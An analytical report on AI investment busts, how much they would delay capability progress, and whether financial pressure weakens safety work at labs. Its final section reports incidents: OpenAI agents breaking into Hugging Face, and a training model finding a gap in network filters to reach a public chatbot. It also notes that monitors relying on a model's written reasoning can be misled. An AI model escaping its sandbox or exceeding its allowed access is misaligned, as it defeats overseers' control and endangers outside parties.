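A developer should finish a project if the remaining cost is less than the finished site would be worth. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for chips bought at the end, and the developer expected it to be worth $11.5 billion. A slump then cuts that value by 40%, to $6.9 billion. If the building is complete and needs only its chips, the developer should spend the last $6 billion. If the developer has spent only $1 billion, on land and foundations, it should stop, because finishing would cost another $9 billion.

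If the value falls by half instead, to $5.75 billion, even the completed building isn't worth filling at current chip prices. It would stay empty until chips became cheaper or demand recovered. Cheaper chips are quite likely, because Nvidia's profit margin is so high that it could cut prices a long way and still make money on each chip.

In a mild case, one or two labs miss their revenue targets while others keep growing. Other tenants take over most of the capacity those labs give up. Developers finish the sites due in the next year or so, postpone many later phases and drop sites that have no tenant. Spending on chips stops growing but doesn't fall, so this wouldn't count as an investment bust.

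In a severe case, most labs' revenue falls short at once and lenders withdraw. Developers finish sites that already have their chips, but many completed buildings remain without equipment. Developers don't start the later phases of large campuses such as the one in Ohio, and neoclouds stop expanding unless they have a strong customer. Spending on chips falls by 70% in two years, slightly more than Nortel's revenue fell between 2000 and 2002.

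The effect on the total stock of computing power depends on three assumptions: the stock grew 2.7-fold in the year before the shock, each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and owners retire 5% of their existing capacity annually. The growth figure lies between estimates of about 2.3 and 3.3 that the research group Epoch AI has published for different sets of chips and years. Spending and the stock both start at 100.

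| | Boom continues | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending in year one | 150 | 100 | 70 |
| Chip spending in year two | 225 | 100 | 30 |
| Computing stock after one year | 222 | 180 | 154 |
| Computing stock after two years | 458 | 280 | 179 |
| Growth during year two | 106% | 56% | 16% |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The boom column is especially uncertain because power shortages could slow construction even if money stayed plentiful. If the chipmaker responded to the severe slump by cutting its prices 30% in year two, the stock would grow about 26% that year instead of 16%.

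The stock keeps growing because most chips are new and owners have little reason to switch them off. It would shrink in the second year of the severe case only if spending on chips fell to about 7% of its original level. If owners retired 15% of their capacity each year instead of 5%, a fall to about 20% would be enough.

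## What does AI financing tell us about how fast AI capabilities will advance?

AI financing is a poor guide to how fast AI capabilities will advance. A supplier can profit from funding a lab even if it thinks the lab's shares are overpriced. Interest rates, which some economists use to measure what investors expect from AI, have risen for several other reasons. Financing matters more as a cause of progress than as a predictor of it, because it determines how much computing power labs can buy. Losing only their suppliers' money would probably delay labs' progress by a few weeks. A severe two-year bust would probably delay it by six months to a year and a half.

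### Do suppliers' investments show what they expect?

Nvidia is well placed to judge the labs because it sees how many chips they want and how far ahead they order. It also has a lot at stake through its shareholdings and guarantees, which may look like a well-informed bet on rapid progress.

However, a supplier needs less confidence in a lab to invest in it than an ordinary investor does. In the three-company loop described earlier, the chipmaker's profit on extra chip sales would make up for a 40% fall in the lab's shares, whereas an investor with nothing to sell would lose money on any fall. Investment by outsiders on the same terms is therefore better evidence about a lab's prospects, unless they are relying on the supplier's judgment.

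Guarantees are even weaker evidence about how fast AI will advance. Nvidia's Ohio guarantees make sense if the company expects only steady demand for computing power into the 2030s, which could happen with little improvement in the models if many more people used them. A large gain in efficiency could also make models much more capable while leaving some data centers empty.

The labs' own commitments are somewhat better evidence, because labs have seen their unreleased models. Anthropic would be unlikely to commit to $895 billion of computing if it thought its models were about to stop improving. But its shareholders would receive most of the gains if the bet succeeded, while suppliers and lenders would bear much of the loss if it failed. A lab could therefore rationally make such commitments even if it thought failure was fairly likely.

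Share prices are also hard to interpret. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that very fast growth would raise companies' future profits but also raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Investors who feared that AI would kill everyone would also pay less for shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models the possibility that investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI, and so accept high prices without expecting high returns. The paper, which AI agents wrote to a Federal Reserve economist's specification, is theoretical and doesn't measure whether investors do this.

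### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better measure. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in 20 years, so borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. They consider two extreme outcomes: AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, and AI that causes human extinction.

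The textbook version of this relationship is approximately

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the annual chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, γ equal to 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. A 10% chance of 30% growth in a given year would raise that year's rate by about 2.2 percentage points, and a 2% chance of extinction would raise it by about 2 points. A 30-year rate averages over the whole period, so a boom that starts in year 20 affects it less.

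Historical evidence gives the theory some support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the data contain few independent 20-year periods. Chow and colleagues also find a link using surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. None of these data include growth near 30%.

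In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Halperin still made a similar argument in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on March 31. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within its historical range. He thought this meant investors weren't confidently forecasting 30% growth, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

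Interest rates are harder to interpret now that AI companies borrow so much. In September, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh named hyperscalers' borrowing as one reason the ten-year Treasury yield had reached 5%, along with a stronger economy and the war with Iran (Roytburg, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, 2026). Many bond investors would say the main reason was the federal deficit.

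The best estimate of the effect comes from AMRO, an organization that monitors East Asian economies. Its economists studied 14 bond issues by five hyperscalers between January 2023 and October 2026. On the days companies announced them, the ten-year Treasury yield rose about 3.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than on other days, and the real yield about 3.1, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). If none of these increases faded, together they would raise the real yield by about 0.4 percentage points. In the formula above, a 2% chance of explosive growth would raise it by about the same amount.

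The true total could be higher, because investors often anticipate large bond sales, or lower, because the effects may fade within days. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* suggests the pressure may ease. Roytburg explains that part of the reasoning is that hyperscalers' bonds once paid almost as little as government debt but now pay the higher rates normal for sound companies, so they compete less directly with Treasuries.

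Halperin sees the borrowing as a second way optimism about AI raises interest rates, since companies borrow because they expect high returns. That's probably right, but the optimists here are the companies building the data centers, and their spending had already shown their optimism. A rate rise caused by their bond sales doesn't mean savers agree with them.

But there is also evidence that AI news lowers interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under a standard model, the average fall would mean that investors lowered either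 their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

It would be odd if good news about AI made people expect slower growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. One is a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which the gains go mainly to people who own AI capital. Everyone else fears losing income and wants safe bonds, so the interest rate on those bonds falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), another reply to Chow and colleagues, objects that growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI led to life-extending treatments, people might save more to afford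 them.

Interest rates could therefore rise or fall if investors came to expect transformative AI. Current rates are still some evidence that markets don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, because that expectation would probably have moved rates noticeably in one direction or the other. But rates are almost useless for forecasting AI capabilities over the next two or three years, because models could improve very quickly in that time without affecting overall economic growth much.

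### How long would a bust delay progress?

The delay depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures gains in that efficiency by how much less computing power a lab now needs to reach the same capability. If computing power grows 4-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold.

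Suppose a bust cuts the growth of computing power to 1.4-fold a year for two years, while algorithms improve as before. Effective compute then grows about 18-fold over those two years instead of 144-fold. Once normal growth resumes, the lab needs about 0.85 years to make up the difference. If the yearly gain from algorithms also falls from 3-fold to 2-fold, the delay is about 1.2 years. The general formula is

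delay = *T* × (1 − ln *s* / ln *n*),

where *T* is the length of the slump in years, *n* is the normal yearly growth factor and *s* is the growth factor during the slump.

The current growth rate for computing is fairly well known. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Estimates for algorithms vary enormously:

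- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6-fold a year, holding the data and the size of the model fixed.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold, from the falling cost of using models.
- Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly later models match an existing level of capability with less training.

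These estimates measure different things. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a lab can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Gundlach's figure leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress people attribute to algorithms. Epoch AI's guess is probably the most relevant, though its range is very wide.

The table uses the severe case from the previous section, in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows by 79% over two years. It assumes that labs' training compute grows at the same rate and that normal growth then resumes. In the last column, each gain from algorithms and data takes twice as long during the slump.

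| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Normal growth in effective compute | Delay if those gains continue | Delay if those gains slow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 0.5 years | 1.2 years |

If algorithms and data keep improving at their normal pace, the delay depends heavily on what that pace is. If their progress slows by half, the delay is between 1.2 and 1.5 years whichever estimate is right. The slump could also last longer than two years, and at Epoch AI's best guess, each additional year would add about four months of delay if algorithms kept improving.

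By the same method, circular financing matters little on its own. Suppliers' announced investments would cover about 13% of OpenAI's planned computing. A one-time cut of 13% would set OpenAI back by about two weeks at 50-fold growth, or about three weeks at 15-fold growth. Even the highest estimate of the suppliers' share, 34%, would mean a delay of only one or two months. A sudden withdrawal by suppliers could do much more harm if it frightened away lenders or left new data centers without guarantees, but most of that damage would come from the wider bust.

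### Would algorithms keep improving?

Some algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore come from using existing ideas with more computing power, and that part would slow automatically in a bust. The evidence is limited because the experiments were tiny by modern standards, and the conclusion about large models requires extrapolating across a factor of 100,000.

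A shortage of money could also slow research directly. Labs need computing power to test new ideas, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data and related costs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), the most detailed forecast, includes this dependence. It forecasts the "time horizon" that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, uses to track progress. An AI agent's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

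Their argument has three steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Second, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments, and ideas may get harder to find. Third, both computing power and the time horizon grew at steady exponential rates in the past, which in this model implies that

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing power,

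where *c* is a constant. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. If computing power grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 4-fold, the time horizon would double about every 29 months instead of every seven. A two-year slump of that kind would cause a delay of about 1.5 years, almost twice as long as in the simple example where algorithms kept improving.

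To check the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about a 10,000-fold range, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. This supports the model, but they don't consider it decisive, since it covers only two families.

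OpenAI's 2025 projections have its computing power growing at about its past rate until around 2028, then slowing. On the old trend, AI agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, the forecast date moves to 2033. For agents that complete these tasks 80% of the time, the delay is about seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because labs reach the easier ones before the slowdown starts. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer, with agents reaching week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

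These delays look much larger than those in the table because the slowdown in this forecast is permanent. They also depend on a strong assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues state, that computing power and not labor limits research. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on existing chips. Allowing for human researchers changes the result only a little. At OpenAI's recent rate of hiring, halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

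Other forecasts are just as sensitive to their assumptions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model that estimates when AI will fully automate coding. One critic found that the model gives a date of 2042 if each doubling of the time horizon requires the same increase in effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues also assume. People who expect automation much sooner are therefore partly assuming that later doublings will require smaller increases than earlier ones.

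### Computing growth may slow without a bust

All these delays are relative to a boom that continues, but growth in computing power will probably slow even without a bust. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. If two labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

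To keep growing 4-fold a year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI has greatly accelerated the economy by then. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending is flat.

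Two other limits could come sooner. Labs have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4-fold a year, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Epoch AI expects labs to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to plan and build, and that investors will want to see returns from one before funding the next.

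Predictions of a slowdown have been wrong before. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warned in an older report that rising costs, scarce chips and technical difficulties meant the slowdown "may have already begun", but training compute kept growing 5-fold a year. This is a good reason not to be too confident about when a slowdown will come, though spending is now so large that rising costs are a much stronger reason to expect one.

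A bust would delay AI progress less than the table shows if growth in training compute is going to slow anyway. If training compute would have grown only 2.5-fold a year without a bust, about the current growth rate of new chip capacity, the severe slump would cause a delay of about five months instead of eight. Both figures use Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

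Growth in the world's new computing capacity has already slowed once without an obvious effect on capabilities. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the later period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 14 points a year. Models without the newer "reasoning" training, which teaches them to work through a problem before answering, improved by only 6 points a year.

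This is weaker evidence against the importance of computing power than it seems, because the leading labs hardly slowed down and have not yet experienced the kind of slowdown that a bust would cause. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing about 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, Epoch AI finds.

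The jump from 6 to 14 points a year shows that a new training method can matter a great deal. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Google DeepMind, however, credited more computing power and investment when one of its models scored above the trend in October 2026. The company was explaining its own success, not reporting a controlled test, and its explanation doesn't separate the effect of computing power from the effects of everything else the money bought.

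If the index keeps rising in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and algorithms improve at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, AI would still become noticeably more capable during a severe two-year slump. Given the delays in the table, the best score would rise by roughly 10 to 18 points, compared with 28 on the current trend.

The cause of a bust would matter too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) argued that marketing had "vastly overrated" what AI could achieve. If a bust happened because models had stopped improving, it would be a symptom of a slowdown that had already begun. But the index has continued to rise since then. Higher interest rates or slower adoption than expected could also cause a bust while models were still improving quickly, so a fall in investment wouldn't by itself be good evidence that the technology had stalled.

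### What could make the delay shorter

The chips already installed would remain useful. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's chips. Google could therefore almost double its lab's computing power without buying more chips, if it were willing to disappoint its cloud customers. In the severe case, a lab that doubled its share of the world's computing power over two years would fall behind by about six months instead of eight.

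Labs could also shift computing power from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing goes into training and the rest into experiments. With that split, a lab could double its largest training run by moving another tenth of its research computing out of experiments. This would produce a better model this year but fewer new ideas for the next one.

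Cheaper computing rental would help labs that still had money. If rental prices fell by half, a lab that cut its computing budget by 30% could still rent 40% more than before. But rental prices were still rising earlier this year. A fall would help labs with long take-or-pay contracts less, because they would have to keep paying the old price. Those contracts would, however, keep providing new capacity to a lab that could pay its bills while its competitors were cutting back.

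Existing chips also get more useful as software improves. The capacity available to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference probably came from newer chips better suited to this work, so the extra gain would be smaller if companies stopped buying new chips.

AI systems that do AI research could make the largest difference. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries. The yearly gain from algorithms and data would have to rise from 10-fold to about 37-fold to fully offset the severe slump.

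Economists model this possibility with a number called the returns to software research. If it is above 1, each improvement helps AI systems make a larger one next, and progress can accelerate without more chips. If it is below 1, the process fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI thinks some of them are too low because they assume slow software progress, but it warns that computing power could become a bottleneck if improvements work only at large scale. A bust would be an unusually good test of which effect is stronger.

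### What happened to telecom technology after the crash

Internet traffic kept growing after the telecom bust, even as equipment makers lost more than half their sales. Carriers had left most of their new fiber unused, and other companies later bought or leased some of it cheaply. Online video and cloud computing eventually used much of the capacity that looked wasted in 2002. The crash hurt internet users much less than it hurt the companies that had built the internet.

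Research suffered more. Bell Labs, where scientists invented the transistor, belonged to Lucent and shrank along with it. In 2008 its new owner, Alcatel-Lucent, ended the lab's basic physics research. Some of the decline had other causes, including spin-offs and the earlier breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly. Nobody knows which discoveries the world missed as a result, so a comparison based only on traffic understates the harm from the crash.

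In a bust, AI would probably slow more than the internet did. According to an argument on Todd's newsletter, AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and a bust would interrupt both. Internet traffic could grow for years on networks that already existed, but labs have so far needed more computing power for each new generation of models.

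Idle chips also lose their value faster than idle fiber. The computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so a chip that spent two years in a warehouse would compete with new ones offering about 2.2 times as much computing power for the same price. Fiber laid in 2000, by contrast, could carry far more traffic a decade later once carriers had installed better equipment at each end.

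## Do large financial commitments squeeze safety work inside AI companies?

Financial pressure has made companies in several other industries somewhat less safe, and AI labs have reasons to respond the same way. But so far there is little direct evidence that a lab has weakened its safety work because of financial pressure. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026 despite huge computing commitments. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it blamed competition and had plenty of cash. The best-documented squeeze was over chips. In 2023, OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and reportedly never delivered it.

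### How financing could affect safety work

Take-or-pay contracts make delays more expensive. Suppose a lab earns $100 billion a year, owes $70 billion for computing power and spends $20 billion on everything else. If it holds back a new model and loses a tenth of its revenue, its $10 billion profit disappears. If its computing bill also fell by a tenth, it would still make $7 billion.

Debts and other fixed commitments can also leave shareholders with less to lose from a disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so society gains more than the safeguard costs. But if the company's shares are worth $100 billion, shareholders can lose at most that much, so the safeguard saves them only $0.5 billion in expected losses. If heavy debts have reduced the value of the shares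 to $30 billion, it saves them $0.15 billion. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986).

Insurance often reduces the problem, because an insurer that would pay for the harm can require precautions. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

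Suppliers that own shares in a lab have mixed incentives. They have less reason than other investors to hold down its computing bill, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* adds that high spending helped to justify higher valuations. But safety work also uses computing power, so a supplier has no particular reason to oppose it. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab must pay the supplier even during a short pause. The supplier would lose money only if the lab slowed down long enough to order less in later years.

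Safety researchers in a lab compete for chips with colleagues who train new models and serve customers. This competition is probably getting more important. Anthropic says in its filing that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so a shortage of computing power now limits how much research a safety team's models can do for it, as well as which experiments it can run.

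Large amounts of money can also help safety, since a lab with none to spare would find it difficult to expand its safety team. In August 2024, three leaders of Google DeepMind's main team for long-term AI safety wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

Failures can also be expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026, "California sues OpenAI"). Business customers may also avoid a lab whose models misbehave. These penalties mostly follow failures that outsiders can see, so they give labs less reason to guard against accidents that haven't happened yet.

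A slump could both help and hurt safety teams. A lab with falling sales and take-or-pay contracts would have spare chips, which it could give to safety researchers at almost no extra cost. But it would also need to spend less on salaries, and researchers whose work brings in no revenue would be easy to lay off.

### What happened in other industries

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw studied injuries at American workplaces in "Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety" (2016). Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt. They also rose after companies unexpectedly lost cash and fell after unexpected gains. The changes after gains and losses are stronger evidence that finances affect safety, because badly run companies might have both high debts and many accidents without one causing the other. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so skimping on safety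 was probably expensive for shareholders in the long run.

Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied a different kind of pressure, the need to meet analysts' profit forecasts, in "Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety" (2017). Compared with companies that missed forecasts or beat them comfortably, companies that met or just beat them had injury rates roughly 5% to 15% higher. They also gave workers heavier workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which suggests that managers had pushed to reach the target. The difference in injury rates was smaller where unions were stronger and where injuries did more to raise a company's insurance premiums.

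Nancy Rose's "Profitability and Product Quality" (1990) covers 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits tended to come before higher accident rates, especially at smaller airlines. Accidents also reduce profits, but they can't explain low profits that came first. Poor management could still have caused both the low profits and the accidents.

Based on these studies, financial pressure would probably have some effect on AI labs, but the studies give little indication of how large it would be. Factory managers and insurers can compare injuries from year to year, while labs have no such record for the accidents they worry about most. Caskey and Ozel's result on insurance premiums suggests that the effect could therefore be larger at labs, since nobody charges them more when they take a small extra risk.

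However, OpenAI and Anthropic have recently had little trouble raising money, so the findings on debt and airline profits are mainly a warning about what could happen after a bust. The finding on profit forecasts applies to rich companies too, so it is more relevant to Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly.

An effect of this size would be very hard to detect at the labs. If they had ten serious safety incidents in a normal year, a 10% increase would mean one more, which could easily happen by chance.

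### How much does a pause cost?

Suppose a lab has to pay $120 billion for computing power in a year and uses 40% of it for research and training. If it stops that work for two weeks and can't use the chips for anything else, it wastes

$120 billion × 40% × 2/52 = about $1.8 billion.

A lab that paid only for what it used would save that $1.8 billion instead. The contract therefore turns a saving into a waste, although it doesn't add to the lab's bill. The waste depends heavily on whether the lab can find other work for the chips:

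| Share of idle chips put to other use | Waste from a two-week pause | Waste from a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 billion | $24 billion |
| Half | $0.9 billion | $12 billion |
| 90% | $0.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

Chips used for training can often serve customers, so the first row is probably too pessimistic for a lab with more demand than it can meet. It is more realistic in a slump, when customers don't want the extra capacity.

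The lab also loses sales by launching its next model later. If the model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $0.8 billion in revenue and a six-month delay costs $10 billion. The loss could be much larger if customers switched to a competitor during the delay and didn't come back.

OpenAI's reported plan to spend $600 billion on computing by 2030 implies an average of roughly $120 billion a year. At that scale, a lab could afford a two-week pause, and even a six-month pause wouldn't necessarily bankrupt a well-funded lab, though few investors would be happy about it.

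Permanent safeguards can cost more than a short pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the lab in the example had to monitor $15 billion of its computing each year, that would add $3 billion to its annual costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for it, so the money has to come out of OpenAI's own margins. A manager looking for savings could reduce monitoring without anyone outside the company noticing.

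### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while staff used smaller runs to test the models' behavior and the new safeguards.

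OpenAI gave two main reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of that policy had committed OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledged that tightening security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which gave safety researchers some priority over other users of the same chips. It didn't cite its finances as a reason to pause or to resume.

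The new rules allow for more interruptions. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). One weakness, Fortune notes, is that the system relies partly on a model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others shows does not always describe the model's motives accurately.

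The safeguards failed about a month later. On September 20, a model that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company had upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades proved insufficient (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

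By the arithmetic above, 11 days without any research or training would waste at most about $1.4 billion. The actual waste was almost certainly lower, because OpenAI's 2026 bill is probably well below the average for the whole period and the pause didn't cover all its models.

These pauses are good evidence that large commitments don't prevent a lab from stopping. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, which Parekh expects it to do next year. But the pauses came after public embarrassments, when continuing would have been risky for the business too. OpenAI was also growing quickly, with annualized revenue reportedly up 70% in the quarter that included both pauses, although later reports imply a lower figure.

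A better test would be a pause that OpenAI began before an accident, or while it was short of money. Its revenue has reportedly stalled since September, so the second kind of test could come fairly soon.

Any effect of money would also be easier to find in what OpenAI did before the attack. It monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which models could use tools. Cost could have been one reason for the gaps, since monitoring uses a lot of computing power, but OpenAI hasn't said so. An honest misjudgment of the risks would explain the gaps equally well.

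In November, OpenAI described further changes in "Managing frontier AI risk". Staff must now write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough, and the company reviews each model before staff use it and again before release. Knowing when reviews will happen should make delays cheaper, because a lab can schedule other work for its chips.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

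In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, Anthropic replaced it with safety "roadmaps" containing goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

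Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company no longer felt unilateral commitments made sense while its competitors were pushing ahead. Anthropic took a similar position in the documents for its share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets this position to mean that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to slow down only if the whole industry does.

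The essay's title suggests a financial explanation. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it, so a pause had become far more expensive. The timing is suggestive, but competition also grew much stronger over the same period. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it changed the policy, so it wasn't short of cash.

Comparing the labs also suggests that competition, more than financial commitments, leads to weaker safety promises. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another company released a dangerous model without similar protections. Google DeepMind said in its own policy that its safeguards would protect society only if other companies adopted comparable ones. Google DeepMind is funded by a very profitable parent company and has no outside investors to satisfy. If financial commitments were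 the main reason for weaker promises, it should have had much less need for such a condition.

The effects of financial commitments and competition are hard to separate completely. A lab that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has more to lose if customers leave for a competitor, so its obligations could make it respond more strongly to competition even if its managers never discuss them when they set safety policy.

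Anthropic has accepted financial losses over another principle. In February it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published in June, cites this costly refusal as a reason not to dismiss the company as hypocritical. But refusing one group of customers costs a company much less than stopping work on the product all its customers want.

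A government order also provided some evidence of how much a short interruption costs. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still about $11.6 billion, roughly two and a half times the previous quarter's (inferred from its published half-year revenue and the third-quarter growth that Mowshowitz reports).

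This suggests that a fast-growing lab can survive losing its best models for a few weeks. It isn't a full test, because the suspension affected only the end of the quarter, and Anthropic could presumably keep working on its next models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* similarly distinguishes withdrawing a lab's latest model from a safety pause, which is supposed to stop the lab from building the next one.

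When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, and that its commitment to developing AI safely hadn't changed. Anthropic avoided the cost of a pause either by spending more on prevention, if it was right about its safeguards, or by accepting more risk, if it was wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and a lab under financial pressure would have an obvious reason to believe its safeguards were sufficient.

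### What changes when a lab goes public?

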